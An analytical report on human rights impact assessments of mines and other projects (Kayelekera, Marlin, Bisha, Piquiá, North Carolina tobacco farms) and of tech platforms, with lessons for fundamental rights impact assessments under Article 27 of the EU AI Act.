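Paladin, an Australian company, began developing the Kayelekera uranium mine in northern Malawi in 2005, with the government as part-owner. A farming settlement of about 300 people grew to around 3,000 by the time production started in 2009. NomoGaia's assessors visited in February 2009, January 2010 and October 2010. They held more than 50 interviews and six focus groups, and over two of the visits spoke to nearly 300 people in a community of about 2,500. They also used decades of health research from the surrounding district on how HIV had spread through a similar rural area. They mainly warned that HIV would spread along the new road and with the arrival of jobseekers, and that Paladin had no policy for dealing with it.

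Paladin responded within six weeks. By October 2010 it was helping to bring antiretroviral drugs to the area, and the ratings had improved for every right except the right to a clean environment, which suffered from a sulphur spill. But nobody knew how many residents had HIV before the mine opened, so the assessors could not tell whether the spread had slowed. The better HIV rating reflected testing, treatment and company policy rather than evidence of fewer infections.

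As at Uchindile, the assessors learned some things only by talking to people. Children from other villages were sleeping in the classrooms of the improved school, where girls were at risk of sexual intimidation. Farmers reported that crops smelling of sulphur sold for less at market, although the stream's acidity had not changed. When the assessors presented their results, unemployed jobseekers objected that their situation had been left out. The assessors held another focus group, heard complaints that the mine hired through family connections, and gave a negative rating as a result.

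*Kayelekera HRIA Monitoring Summary* (Salcito and Wielga, 2015) sets out four rounds of ratings of a uranium mine's impacts side by side, from 2009 to 2015. By the last round, the mine had been idle for more than a year because the price of uranium had collapsed. Its workforce had shrunk from over 1,000 to just over 200, and many small businesses had closed. Salcito and Wielga still judged the mine's impacts "generally positive" because the ratings compare each round with the time before the mine. A comparison with 2013 would have shown a loss for many of the same people.

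Their main criticism was that neither Paladin nor the government published data on the water around the mine. Paladin tested the water regularly and reported the results to the government, and NomoGaia had been asking for the data to be made public since 2009. Salcito and Wielga treated the secrecy itself as a harm to people's rights to take part in public life and to live without fear. "We can't see uranium—how do I know what it does?" one resident asked them.

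CRIIRAD, a French laboratory that campaigns on nuclear safety, took its own samples with a Malawian organisation in 2012 and published the results in 2015. In a stream below the pit, it measured 65 becquerels (a unit of radioactivity) of uranium per litre, about 46 times the 1.4 found in a 1990 study, long before the mine opened. Paladin called the report's author a biased activist and had not responded to the uranium figure by October 2015. But the mine's environmental staff told NomoGaia that they had discovered the contamination themselves in 2012 and diverted the stream into a lined pond without telling the public. Most of CRIIRAD's other samples, including those from downstream rivers and village boreholes, were consistent with Paladin's claim that the water was safe.

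Four rounds of scoring did not reveal the contaminated stream. The mine's staff had found the contamination the year before Salcito and her co-authors visited in October 2013, but their account of the visit described residents' fears about the environment as unsupported by data. NomoGaia learned of the contamination in 2015, when the assessors had CRIIRAD's figures to ask about.

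## Why did assessments of mines and oil projects fail?

Assessors at the Kayelekera mine missed a contaminated stream in four rounds of scoring because they had no water data. Better measurement would have solved that problem, but not the problems that made other assessments fail.

An assessment fails at measurement when the assessors cannot establish what happened to people's rights, or get it wrong. It fails at independence when someone with a stake in the result controls the questions or evidence, at timing when it comes too late to prevent harm, and at consequence when nobody has to act on it. Two published assessments of Canadian-owned gold mines, Marlin in Guatemala and Bisha in Eritrea, show how different these failures are. The consultant Lloyd Lipsett worked on both.

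### Marlin: the assessment that opponents refused to join

The Marlin mine was in San Miguel Ixtahuacán and Sipacapa, two poor municipalities whose people are mostly Mam and Sipakapense Maya. In 1996, Guatemala ratified Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which requires governments to consult indigenous peoples before allowing mining on their land. However, Guatemala never set up a procedure for these consultations.

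In January 2005, soldiers and police fired on unarmed protesters who had blocked mining equipment for 40 days. They killed one man and injured at least 20 people, according to *Goldcorp Inc.'s Marlin mine*, a case study by CNCA, a Canadian coalition of campaign groups. That June, Sipacapa held its own vote on the mine. *Guatemalas Submissions to IACHR regarding Precautionary Measures Hearing 2011* (2011), by COPREDEH, the Guatemalan president's human rights office, lists 13 communities that voted against it. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2007 that the vote was not binding.

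Many residents had therefore already given their answer when the investors' delegation arrived in early 2008. On Common Ground's *Human Rights Assessment of Goldcorp's Marlin Mine* (2010) gives the terms of the agreement that the investors and Goldcorp signed that March. Goldcorp paid for the assessment and gave up any right to edit the report. A three-person steering committee ran the project, with one member each from Goldcorp, the shareholders and Guatemalan civil society. Neither Maya people had its own seat. The assessment was meant to improve how the company respected human rights, on the assumption that the mine would stay.

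The consultants, a Vancouver firm, wanted residents to help design the assessment. But Guatemala was debating its mining law in early 2009, and many people had come to see the assessment as a symbol of the mine. Meetings to ask community authorities whether they would take part increasingly ended in conflict and threats of violence. The consultants feared they were putting people at risk, so in May 2009 they and the committee narrowed the project to company policies, existing documents and whatever interviews they could get. They dropped the word "impact" from its title and gave up the planned peer review by International Alert, a London peacebuilding organisation.

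Local leaders in San Miguel then helped the team find people to interview. Of the 213 local participants, only 35 lived in Sipacapa, and about ten of those worked for the mine. The organisations most opposed to the mine refused to meet the team. In December 2009 FREDEMI, a community group that opposed the mine, complained to Canada's National Contact Point, the government office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. According to CNCA, FREDEMI asked for an independent investigation, but the office offered a dialogue with the company.

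The refusals make some of the assessment's figures hard to use. The consultants reported that few of the nearly 350 people they spoke to wanted the mine closed, but people who wanted it closed had the strongest reason to refuse to take part.

### What the consultants found in May 2010, and what happened next

The findings were severe for a report the company had paid for. The consultants used "infringement" where the company's actions had made someone's human rights situation worse, and "failure to respect" where its inaction had. They found that Montana Exploradora, Goldcorp's local subsidiary, had infringed freedom of association by punishing workers who tried to form a union in 2006, some of whom it dismissed. It had infringed the right to property by breaking promises of jobs and projects that had persuaded people to sell their land. It had failed to respect indigenous peoples' rights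 by consulting communities without involving the government. The consultants found no evidence that the company had infringed the right to water, and had too little data to reach any finding on health.

The labels were not defined entirely consistently. In the introduction, "failure to respect" includes inaction that creates only a potential for harm, but in the summary of findings it covers only inaction that has made things worse. The consultants applied this label to the mine's closure plan, although closure had not yet harmed anyone, so that finding fits only the introduction's definition.

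The committee had also chosen the consultants' checklist, the Danish Institute's Human Rights Compliance Assessment, which rates answers red, yellow or green. The consultants rated a question red only if every indicator under it showed non-compliance, and green only if every indicator showed compliance, so a question was yellow whether one or nine of its ten indicators were bad. As a result, 217 of the 243 questions they answered were yellow.

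The consultants' most demanding recommendation was that Goldcorp stop buying land, exploring, expanding the mine and converting exploration licences into mining licences. The halt was to last until the state took an effective part in consultation and the communities had agreed on how future land purchases would work. The consultants did not ask Goldcorp to stop producing gold.

The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, a body of the Organization of American States, did ask Guatemala to suspend the mine and protect 18 Maya communities. It made the request on 20 May 2010, three days after the report came out, in response to a 2007 petition. This did not contradict the consultants, because the two were applying different tests. The consultants looked for evidence that the mine had damaged people's health and found too little to reach a conclusion. The Commission was ordering precautionary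 measures, which are meant to prevent irreparable harm before anyone has proved it, so it could ask for a suspension despite the gap in the health records that kept the consultants from making a finding. The same reasoning is behind putting severity before likelihood.

Guatemala did not suspend the mine. In July 2011 the government declared that Marlin complied with the law and had damaged neither the environment nor local people's health. Goldcorp, the mine's owner, says on its page *Marlin* that water samples collected by the company and by a community monitoring committee supported this. The consultants had already warned that the committee's dependence on company money undermined its credibility with some residents. CNCA objects that the government relied on 23 studies that it never published. The University of London project Legal Cultures of the Subsoil records in *2007 IACHR Petition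 and Precautionary Measures regarding Marlin Mine Authorization* that the Commission withdrew its request for a suspension in December 2011 and asked the state to keep mining from contaminating the communities' water.

Goldcorp responded to the assessment on 30 June 2010 in a 32-page document, according to the Vancouver business newspaper BIV (*Goldcorp takes steps to improve human rights at Marlin*). It published updates in October 2010 and April 2011, and in a 2012 statement it called itself diligent in carrying out the recommendations. Its next listed update came in June 2017, the month it began closing the mine. The consultancy BSR reviewed Goldcorp's commitments in *Marlin Mine at Closure*, dated the same month. CNCA, relying on civil society groups, reports that the company had completed 24 of 42 recommendations by then, and that it never carried out the halt on land purchases, exploration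 and expansion.

### Bisha: conscripts whom the assessors did not find

Nevsun, another Vancouver company, owned 60 per cent of the Bisha mine in western Eritrea, and the Eritrean state owned the rest. Eritreans must do national service, which by law lasts 18 months for people under 40, but the state can extend it indefinitely. Critics regard work by conscripts kept beyond the 18 months as forced labour, and they said that Segen, a state-owned construction company, had used such conscripts at Bisha. Human Rights Watch testified about the mine to a Canadian parliamentary subcommittee in February 2013, and that July Nevsun hired Lipsett's firm to assess it.

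LKL International Consulting's *Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Bisha Mine in Eritrea* (2014) concluded that the mine had screened out conscripts since 2009. The assessors spent nine days in Eritrea in October 2013, when they held 44 formal interviews, and ten days in January 2014, when they held 36. Segen's workers said that the state had discharged them from national service, and spot-checks of personnel files at Segen's headquarters turned up the discharge papers.

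This evidence describes the workforce of 2013 and 2014. Construction had begun in September 2008, before the screening, and the assessors decided not to confirm or deny allegations about the past. They did not have time to check every contractor thoroughly, and the files they checked belonged to the company under suspicion. They interviewed managers, officials, traditional leaders and current workers, but their list of groups consulted does not include former conscripts who had left the country.

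The assessors acknowledged most of these limits. They proposed stronger grievance procedures for people with old complaints instead of investigating the past, so a conscript would have to complain to a company partly owned by the state that conscripted him.

In June 2014 Lipsett testified to the same subcommittee beside Nevsun's vice-president for corporate social responsibility. The committee had arranged the joint appearance (Canadian House of Commons, *SDIR Committee Meeting*, 2014). That November three Eritreans sued Nevsun in British Columbia, alleging that forced labourers had built the mine under threat of torture and that Nevsun was an accomplice (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Nevsun denies accusations of human rights abuses at Eritrea mine*). Nevsun's chief executive called the allegations unfounded.

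In June 2015 a UN commission of inquiry reported that Nevsun had used forced labour at Bisha after it was required to hire state contractors, including Segen. Mining Weekly's *Internal audit under way at Nevsun as report alleges forced Eritrean labour* reports that one witness told the commission Eritrean soldiers had raped and tortured her, then released her with an apology when she showed them a Nevsun identity card. Her account shows how much the mine's name mattered to the military, but it is not itself evidence of forced labour.

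Nevsun replied that the commission had not visited the mine or the country, had refused to engage with the company, and had ignored the "independent human rights impact assessment". The company was now using the assessment to rebut past allegations that the assessors had declined to confirm or deny. Nevsun was right that the commission never visited, but LKL noted in its own report that Eritrea was reluctant to give UN human rights bodies access.

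Lipsett's firm, LKL International Consulting, then audited the mine again for Nevsun and the Eritrean state mining company. Its *Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Bisha Mine in Eritrea* (2015) found no evidence of forced labour, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Nevsun releases new report on Eritrean operations, refuting forced labour findings* (2015). The lawsuit did not resolve the disagreement either. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed the case to proceed in February 2020, but the parties settled on confidential terms later that year, before any trial.

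### Judged by Götzmann's criteria

In a 2017 article, Nora Götzmann, lead author of the Danish toolbox, proposed five criteria for a meaningful HRIA. Assessors should apply international human rights standards, consider the full scope of impacts, follow a process that respects human rights, and ensure accountability. They should also use human rights considerations to judge how severe the impacts are and how to respond.

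| Criterion | Marlin | Bisha |
|---|---|---|
| International standards | Largely met. The consultants held the company to ILO Convention 169, although it had complied with Guatemalan law. | Partly met. The assessors cited the ILO's conventions on forced labour, but thought it more fruitful to discuss local law and company policy in Eritrea than international standards. |
| Full scope of impacts | Partly met. The report covers seven subjects in detail, with little from Sipacapa. | Not met. The assessors left the construction period unresolved. |
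| Process that respects rights | Not met. The consultants protected people's safety and anonymity, but affected communities had no say over the design. | Not met. Former conscripts took no part. |
| Accountability | Partly met. Goldcorp published the report and three updates, but nobody could enforce the recommendations. | Weak. Nevsun published the report, and the same consultant audited progress. |
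| Severity and response | Partly met. The consultants put existing harms and serious risks first. | Weak. They proposed screening, training and complaint procedures, with no remedy for people who might already have been forced to work. |

The process failed in both cases, but better information could have changed more at Bisha than at Marlin. The Marlin assessors had already established that the company had broken promises to people who sold land and had not consulted lawfully, and Goldcorp still did not accept the halt. Better data might have changed much only on health. At Bisha, reliable evidence about who built the mine could have reversed the central finding. Marlin is therefore mainly a failure of consequence, made worse by bad timing. Bisha is mainly a failure of measurement, caused partly by the lack of independence.

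### Missing baselines and restricted access

Critics most often trace failures of measurement to a missing baseline. At the Marlin mine, Montana bought more than 600 parcels of land without recording how the sellers lived beforehand or following them afterwards. The consultants thought that perhaps most sellers had gained and others had become worse off, but they could not say how many. Montana also did not survey nearby houses before blasting began. When cracks appeared in the houses, later studies could not prove that the mine had caused them, although they ruled out every other reasonable explanation.

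The consultants examined the company's policies instead. They reasoned that an allegation of harm was more likely to be true if the company had no safeguard against that harm. This inference is fair but weak, because a missing policy does not show that anyone was hurt. It would also be a mistake to infer from a good screening policy at Bisha in 2013 that nobody used conscripts there in 2008.

Restricted access is harder to fix. Practitioners respond by interviewing people privately, promising confidentiality and comparing sources, and LKL did all three. Companies also say that their critics often have worse access than the assessors do, as Nevsun said of the UN commission. Both sides at Bisha had biased samples, because workers still in Eritrea had strong reasons not to complain, while people who left and came forward were more likely than others to have suffered.

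The two biases do not matter equally, because credible testimony from a few former conscripts would be enough to establish that forced labour occurred, while denials from any number of current workers could not rule it out for earlier years. Neither group could show how many conscripts there were. That would require complete records from the construction period, which the state contractors controlled.

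### Who pays, and who can check

CNCA argues that Goldcorp should have ensured that its assessment was fully independent from the outset. Goldcorp replies that a mixed committee directed the work. The findings support Goldcorp on one point, since they were not favourable even though it paid for the report. AP4, one of the Swedish pension funds that had asked for the assessment, praised its clear guidance on improving conditions for communities in a notice titled *Human Rights Impact Assessment of Goldcorp's Marlin Mine in Guatemala*. But the sponsors influenced the assessment before the writing began, by choosing the checklist and agreeing on the question, when many residents wanted to ask a different one.

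At Bisha, who paid the consultant mattered less than the Eritrean state's control. The state co-owned the mine, owned the contractor under suspicion, and decided when conscripts could leave service. A consultant paid by a charity would have faced the same frightened witnesses. The 2015 audit had another problem, because the firm was judging progress on its own recommendations.

Secrecy, as with BP's Tangguh assessment, makes these problems worse. Companies and consultants say it protects informants and commercial information. At Marlin, every interviewee asked to remain anonymous, which is a good reason to withhold interview notes but not the 243 checklist answers, which the consultants withheld because the questions were proprietary. LKL likewise gave its detailed worksheets on each issue only to the mine's owners. But both main reports were public, so secrecy explains little of what went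 wrong in these two cases.

### Arriving too late

On Common Ground attributed some of the limits of its work to assessing a mine after the fact in the middle of a conflict. The mine had been running for three years when the team arrived, and the land purchases had already divided people. The International Finance Corporation could have asked for an HRIA before approving its loan in 2004. Its Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, which handles grievances about the lender's projects, examined a complaint about Marlin in 2005. According to CNCA, the ombudsman recommended further study and monitoring, and observed that residents and the company did not trust each other.

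Companies reply that a late assessment can still improve what they do next. Goldcorp built human rights into its company-wide management system in 2014, a change it credits to its experience at Marlin. The change may have helped people near its other mines, but it came four years after the report and three years before Marlin closed.

Article 27 of the AI Act removes this cause for new systems, but deployers then lack the evidence available to a late assessment. *On Common Ground*, for example, could draw on workers' accounts of what had happened to them when they tried to form a union.

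### Nobody has to act

Goldcorp and Nevsun both followed up on their assessments, but Goldcorp's updates left a gap of more than six years, most of the period when someone could still have held the company to its promises. Nevsun's audit came sooner, but the original assessor conducted it. NomoGaia's repeat visits to Uchindile and Kayelekera were more independent of the companies, though they still depended on the companies' willingness to grant access.

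No assessor could stop a project. Consultants generally regard this as outside their role, and On Common Ground stated that it was not making legal judgements. Goldcorp also had a practical reason to object to the proposed halt, whether or not it relied on it. The halt would have ended only once the state took an effective part in consultation, and Guatemala had not set up a procedure in the 14 years since it ratified the treaty, so Goldcorp could not have known how long it would have to wait. Without a halt, however, the same delay harmed the communities, as the mine went on buying their land.

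The Inter-American Commission had more authority than a consultant, and Guatemala still did not suspend the mine. CNCA concludes that companies should have a legal duty to prevent such harm, and that communities should be able to sue them in Canada. The Bisha lawsuit partly supports this. It gave three people a way to reach a settlement, which no assessment had done, but it took nearly six years and ended without a ruling on the facts.

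The AI Act leaves a similar gap. Article 27 does not require the market surveillance authority to approve a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), and does not bar a deployer from using a system that its own assessment shows to be harmful. To stop such use, the authority would have to act under other parts of the Act.

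## What do affected people add that outside assessors miss?

Many residents near the Marlin mine refused to join an assessment whose question Goldcorp and its investors had already set. A method for communities to assess investment projects themselves already existed. Rights & Democracy, a human rights body created by the Canadian parliament, began developing it in 2004, and local groups tested it in Argentina, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Peru, the Philippines and Tibet. Oxfam and the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH), a network of national human rights organisations, joined in 2009, and the method became an online guide called *Getting it Right* in 2011. Rights & Democracy closed the following year, but its partners maintained the guide.

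### How a community runs its own assessment

A local organisation leads a community-based assessment, usually with help from a larger one that can supply legal or scientific expertise. The local organisation first has to find out whether residents want an assessment. FIDH's training manual, *Community-Based Human Rights Impact Assessment*, tells organisers not to go ahead unless the community, or a significant part of it, is in favour. *Community-based human rights impact assessments*, Oxfam America and Rights & Democracy's report on a 2010 meeting of 13 organisations interested in the method, gives other reasons not to go ahead. An assessment may put people in danger, or there may be no way to collect enough data. Residents who want to stop a project that has not started may do better to lobby against it.

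The team and the residents then agree on a goal and choose which rights to examine. In company-led methods, the team usually sets the scope before meeting the people affected. According to the *HRIA/HRDD Methodology Review* (2023) by ARTICLE 19, a London-based organisation that defends freedom of expression, teams using the Danish Institute's toolbox normally meet rights-holders after gathering detailed background information, by which time the scope has largely taken shape.

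Residents are the first source of evidence, but Oxfam America and Rights & Democracy advise checking testimony against second and third sources, interviewing people on all sides, and recording benefits as well as harms. The two organizations would trust a university's data on a mining company over data from a well-known anti-mining group. Residents comment on the draft before publication, and the assessment team explains it aloud where many people cannot read.

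The goal also affects what goes into the report. A report for a court would stress legal concepts and play down personal testimony, while one for the public would do the opposite. This makes sense for a campaign, but it means two teams with the same facts could publish quite different accounts.

The team invites the company to take part. If the company refuses, the team documents each attempt to involve it and may approach shareholders instead. The 2010 report suggests giving companies an estimate of what a polluted water source would cost them, which may persuade them more than an argument about the right to water.

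### A neighbourhood in Brazil and tobacco fields in North Carolina

Piquiá de Baixo was a neighbourhood beside a group of pig iron factories in Maranhão, in north-eastern Brazil. In 2011, FIDH and two Brazilian organisations published an assessment made with its residents. Part of the evidence came from a health questionnaire that residents filled in with help from community leaders. The assessment found breathing, eye and skin problems, severe and sometimes fatal burns from industrial waste dumped near homes, and lawsuits that had brought no remedy. It made 39 recommendations to public bodies and companies.

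FIDH's *Piquiá Stood Up for Their Rights* (2019) found that by 2018 the responsible institutions had carried out none of the recommendations fully, three partly, seven poorly and 29 not at all. The 29 included every recommendation on health and the environment. The count is a little harsh, because FIDH treated a recommendation as not carried out if the problem persisted and the institution did not reply. But the government of Maranhão acknowledged that the factories did not fully meet the conditions of their licences.

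In October 2024, 312 families received the keys to homes in a new neighbourhood, according to FIDH's *Brazil* (2024). It is hard to say how much the assessment contributed to the move. In 2008, before it began, 95 per cent of residents had already concluded that they had to move. Twenty-one of them had sued one of the factories in 2005, and they later won. The residents used the 2011 report to put their case to the Inter-American Commission and UN experts, and FIDH credits most of the progress to their pressure. By 2018, 130 of the 312 families had left because they could not live with the pollution and the risk of accidents.

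The second case concerns migrant workers in North Carolina's tobacco fields. A farm workers' union, the Farm Labor Organizing Committee, assessed their conditions with Oxfam's support. It visited 34 labour camps in five counties between May and September 2010. It focused on workers without temporary farm visas because fewer than 9 per cent of the state's farm workers had one, according to INDY Week's *The basis of the report*. In Oxfam America's *Farmworkers in America*, 22 of the 86 workers interviewed about pay reported earning less than the minimum wage. Workers also reported filthy housing, child labour and forced labour.

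Watson, Tamir and Kemp (2013), in *Human rights impact assessment in practice*, count greater knowledge of human rights among the main outcomes. Changes in the company's conduct are harder to find. Oxfam and the union took the findings to shareholder meetings of Reynolds American, a major buyer of the tobacco. The union complained to Reynolds about one farm in 2015 and again in 2019, and The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *A US farmer was accused of abusing his workers* (2022) reports that the company kept buying from it. Communities, like the consultants at Marlin, therefore have trouble getting companies to act on their findings.

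### Why participation might be necessary

Defenders of participation by affected people argue that an assessment without it will be wrong or incomplete. This is a stronger claim than the common defense that participation is a courtesy to people who have suffered.

The best evidence comes from an inspection at Piquiá in December 2017. Maranhão's environmental agency had inspected the factories only a handful of times since 2010, relied mainly on the companies' own monitoring data, and had no equipment to measure air quality. This time, representatives of the residents came along for the first time. They showed the inspectors places that earlier visits had missed, including points outside the company's site, next to people's homes, where one factory took in and discharged its furnace cooling water. The agency and the factories were the same as before, so the new information very probably came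 from the residents. But the residents could not measure what was in the water, which still required a laboratory.

Outsiders can also ask questions that mean something else to the people answering. A Bolivian team held a workshop on "derechos humanos" (human rights) for a Guaraní community. Participants explained that "humano" meant death in their language, so they had thought the subject was the rights of dead people. With a questionnaire, the team might have collected answers without noticing the misunderstanding. Oxfam America complains that companies often don't speak with affected people at all, relying instead on desk research or talking only to officials and international organisations.

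Affected people can also help assessors judge how severe a harm is. The toolbox's rule is that severity should reflect the views of the people affected, and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Analysing Impacts* applies this rule to digital activities. In 2005, a Canadian company opened a mine on the peak of Mount Canatuan, a mountain in the Philippines that the Subanon people consider sacred. A land survey could measure the mine's area, but the assessors would have to learn from the Subanon what losing the peak meant to them. The same applies to more common harms. Someone without savings may lose their home over a month's delay in a benefit payment that would only annoy someone with savings.

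Severity does not depend entirely on what people report, though. People who have lived with bad conditions for years may describe them as normal, and frightened people may describe them as good. If assessors adopted each person's rating, they would give the least weight to harm done to those who had learned to expect little. Testimony is better used to establish how an interference affects someone's life, which assessors can then compare with a human rights standard.

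Some people also have a right to take part, whether or not it improves the findings. ILO Convention 169 gives this right to indigenous peoples. Article 27 of the EU Charter gives workers a right to information and consultation within their companies. The UN disability convention, which the EU has joined, requires public authorities to consult disabled people on decisions that concern them. The Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Stakeholder Engagement* makes meaningful participation a prerequisite for any assessment of human rights impacts. But EU law gives no comparable general right to people applying for a loan, for example, so the case for consulting them rests mostly on the first two arguments.

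Assessments that involve affected people can still use numbers. The residents of Piquiá filled in a health survey, and the union in North Carolina counted underpaid workers. Participation changes who decides what is worth counting and who gets asked.

### Where the method runs into trouble

It is often unclear who speaks for a community. The phrase "a significant part of it" sets no threshold, so the organisers decide what counts as significant. At Piquiá a 95 per cent majority made this easy. Elsewhere a mine may offer the only jobs, and Oxfam America and Rights & Democracy warn that an assessment can deepen the split between residents who want the work and those who want the mine gone. FIDH admits that some teams include people strongly opposed to the project. It recommends consulting more widely and having the larger partner organisation make sure that the report reflects different opinions.

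Under this method, no assessment takes place if the community refuses. This respects the refusal, but it means the published assessments come mostly from places where people had already organised and had outside allies. They are poor evidence of what happens where nobody has organised, which may well be where people are worst off.

Taking part can also be dangerous. The Brazilian assessment recorded that people who spoke out were harassed personally and through the courts, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *How much are human rights worth*. In another case, a company ran a campaign against the organisation doing the assessment. As at Marlin, anonymity protects people but makes their evidence harder to check.

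The work is also slow. The research coordinator in the Philippines had been visiting the community for at least two years before the assessment began. FIDH reports that teams usually underestimate the effort, and that earlier teams needed several months just to draft, review and prepare the report. Unlike companies, village associations generally cannot pay consultants for this time.

The results are hard to compare across sites. According to Watson and colleagues, the guide generates interview questions from the concerns community members raise, so two communities will answer different questions. Even the count of underpaid tobacco workers applies only to the 86 people interviewed. A regulator could not use such reports to rank farms or factories, but could use them to decide where to send an inspector, which requires much less precision.

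Finally, a community's shared view can hide harm to some of its members. Men who get jobs at a mine may outnumber the women who care for children made ill by its waste. The usual precaution is to hold separate sessions for women and marginalised groups, but this helps only if the report also sets out their views separately, even when the majority disagrees.

### When the people affected have never met

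The residents of Piquiá could see the factories and talk to their neighbours about them. People assessed by an AI system are usually scattered, and many don't know that a system was involved. A woman whose loan application is rejected has no reason to think she belongs to a group of affected people, and she cannot easily find the others.

CLARITI (Community-led Assessment of Rights Impacts in the Technology Industry) is the closest thing to a community-led method for this setting. Ranking Digital Rights, a group that evaluates technology and telecoms companies, developed it with support from ARTICLE 19, whose 2023 review had found no existing tool that communities could use to assess technology companies. In that review, ARTICLE 19 took *Getting it Right* as its foundation but criticised its wording as potentially adversarial and its impact analysis for ignoring the UN Guiding Principles.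 ARTICLE 19 also noted that, of the methods it compared, only NomoGaia's had a scoring system, and promised to consider whether scores would be useful.

CLARITI uses scores. Ranking Digital Rights' *Introducing CLARITI* (2025) describes eight phases, from assembling a team to approaching the company, and offers a choice of 11 impacts. The report template, ARTICLE 19's *Community Assessment of Rights Impacts in the Tech Industry* (2024), lists six causes of harm to freedom of expression (such as government censorship), four to privacy, and one to non-discrimination (decision-making algorithms).

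In 2024, Legal Initiatives for Vietnam assessed Facebook's impact on human rights, and Human Rights in China, founded by Chinese students and scientists abroad, did the same for X, formerly Twitter. For its *Community Led Human Rights Impact Assessment of X*, Human Rights in China consulted 20 activists, lawyers, journalists and students, half of them in mainland China, where people need special software to reach X. It also interviewed a former X employee, who confirmed that X no longer had a human rights team.

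The activists explained that a suspension from X can cut someone off from most of their contacts, because domestic platforms are censored and other foreign ones have few Chinese users. They also described a wave of attacks in August 2024, in which accounts posing as X's support staff tricked activists into giving up their passwords. Xiang Li, an activist in the United States, lost control of her account, compared experiences with others and warned her followers.

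The team then had to turn these accounts into a "salience score" based on Ruggie's three tests of severity and on likelihood. Suspensions and other errors caused by overreliance on AI moderation scored 73, and the paid verification badge scored 43. The team entered a reach of under 10 per cent for both, because the method measures reach against the whole population and few people in China use X. Yet both problems affected the overwhelming majority of those consulted. The method gives its highest rating for reach only when an impact affects more than half the population, so it gives lower scores to harm concentrated on a small group, the kind community-led assessment is supposed to bring out.

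The gap between 73 and 43 comes from gravity and reversibility, since reach and likelihood were rated the same. Human Rights in China rated the moderation errors as impossible to undo because activists who lose access to information might end up detained or dead, though it conceded that this might not be a direct result. The activists' testimony is good evidence of how suspensions affect their work, but the score depends largely on the more speculative link between losing access to information and being detained or killed.

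ARTICLE 19's template includes the sentence "rightsholders vividly expressed how your company's actions have impacted them" before any team has consulted anyone, and the sentence appears almost unchanged in the report on X. Quotations from the activists follow it there, so the consultation clearly took place, but a less careful team could leave the sentence in and add very little.

The activists could not see inside the system. Some believed that X was secretly hiding their posts (shadow banning), which X denies. A user can notice a sudden fall in readers but usually cannot tell whether an algorithm, a government request or chance caused it. The activists were also unusually well connected and already knew one another. CLARITI covers only online platforms and telecoms operators, so it would need adapting before a tenants' group, for instance, could use it to assess a housing office.

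*Assembling Accountability* (2021), a report from the New York research institute Data & Society, argues that an "impact" is something assessors and institutions construct to stand in for the harm that people experience. If the people harmed have no part in choosing the measure, an assessment can report a low impact while the harm continues. The *Framework for Meaningful Engagement* (2023), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law in The Hague, gives more practical advice. It asks for a shared purpose, a trustworthy process and a visible impact, so that participants learn what changed because of them.

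Assessors can find scattered people through organisations that already help them, such as debt advisers, welfare rights groups and trade unions. Those organisations mostly know people who sought help, so they tend to miss people who gave up after the first refusal. Public bodies may also have a standing panel. Amsterdam consulted one that included welfare recipients about a model for checking benefit applications, and the panel objected to it.

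### What Article 27 requires

Article 27 of the AI Act does not require a deployer to consult anyone. Recital 96 suggests involving affected groups, but recitals help courts interpret a law and do not create duties of their own. The European Parliament's 2023 version would have required most deployers to involve representatives of affected people as far as possible and to give the bodies they consulted six weeks to respond, but the final text does not include these requirements.

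Data protection law is slightly stricter. An organisation carrying out a data protection impact assessment must, where appropriate, seek the views of the people whose data it will use, or of their representatives. "Where appropriate" gives organisations wide discretion, but one that never considered whether to seek those views would be in breach.

The AI Act helps with the problem of people not knowing that a system judged them. Deployers of listed high-risk systems will have to tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them, and employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using one at work. Workers may hear about a system early enough to comment on it. Applicants for housing benefit will probably hear only when the system is already handling their case, which is too late to contribute to the first FRIA but not to an update.

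A housing office could therefore complete its first assessment without speaking to a single applicant. If it copies in parts of a DPIA for which it consulted applicants, the assessment may include their views, but the office will have asked them about the use of their data, and perhaps not about what happens to them after a wrongful refusal.

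## Can interference with a right be placed on a scale?

A housing office that consults its applicants will hear about different problems. One woman objects to officials reading her bank records, while a man whose application failed was never told why. The office then has to state how badly its system affects privacy and the right to an effective remedy. Some lawyers think rating severity makes no sense, because a right is either respected or violated.

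### Respected or violated

The dispute began with the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which deals with risks to people's "rights and freedoms". In a conference paper, Gellert, Rommetveit and van Dijk (2014) placed risk and rights in different fields of knowledge and asked what relation the law was creating between them. They developed the argument in *A risk to a right?* (2016), warning that merging the two could change the meaning of both in unpredictable ways. For example, a company might come to treat privacy as something to keep at an acceptable level, like noise in a factory. They thought the new assessments might put privacy and data protection at risk.

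The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt objects to framing the question around harm. At a conference in Utrecht, she reminded the audience that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) looks for a violation and does not require proof of harm, according to COHUBICOL's *Hildebrandt stresses the need to steer free from harm-approach*. Suppose an official reads an applicant's bank records without permission and never tells anyone. The applicant loses no money and suffers no distress, so a scale of harm would show nothing, but the official has still violated her right to privacy.

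Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, discuss an attempt by the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave to fit risk into this view. Yeung and Bygrave regard rights as protecting human dignity, which no one can observe and count. In Malgieri and Santos's reading, Yeung and Bygrave treat a risk to a right as doubt about whether a practice would violate it, and they call for more caution as the doubt grows. They also accept that some violations are larger than others, as reading five years of diaries is a larger violation than reading one private letter.

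The yes-or-no view is more compatible with assessing risk than its defenders sometimes suggest. A coin lands on one side or the other and still has a probability of landing heads, so we can ask how likely a court would be to find a violation. But probability alone doesn't help an office choose between two certain violations when it can afford to fix only one this year. Malgieri and Santos also complain that Yeung and Bygrave give assessors no criteria except closeness to a "clear" violation and don't settle who decides what is clear.

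### From staring to filming

Malgieri and Santos, who teach law at Leiden and Utrecht, agree that a right is either violated or not, but argue that interference comes in degrees. Few people would dispute the order of their privacy examples, which run from the slightest interference to the worst: staring at someone in a crowd, filming them there, filming them in their living room through an open window, and filming them on the toilet.

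They conclude that an assessor should rate the severity of interferences, and they propose three groups of parameters for this. They set likelihood aside because an assessor has to know what the event is before estimating its probability, and because they think existing methods for estimating likelihood are more precise.

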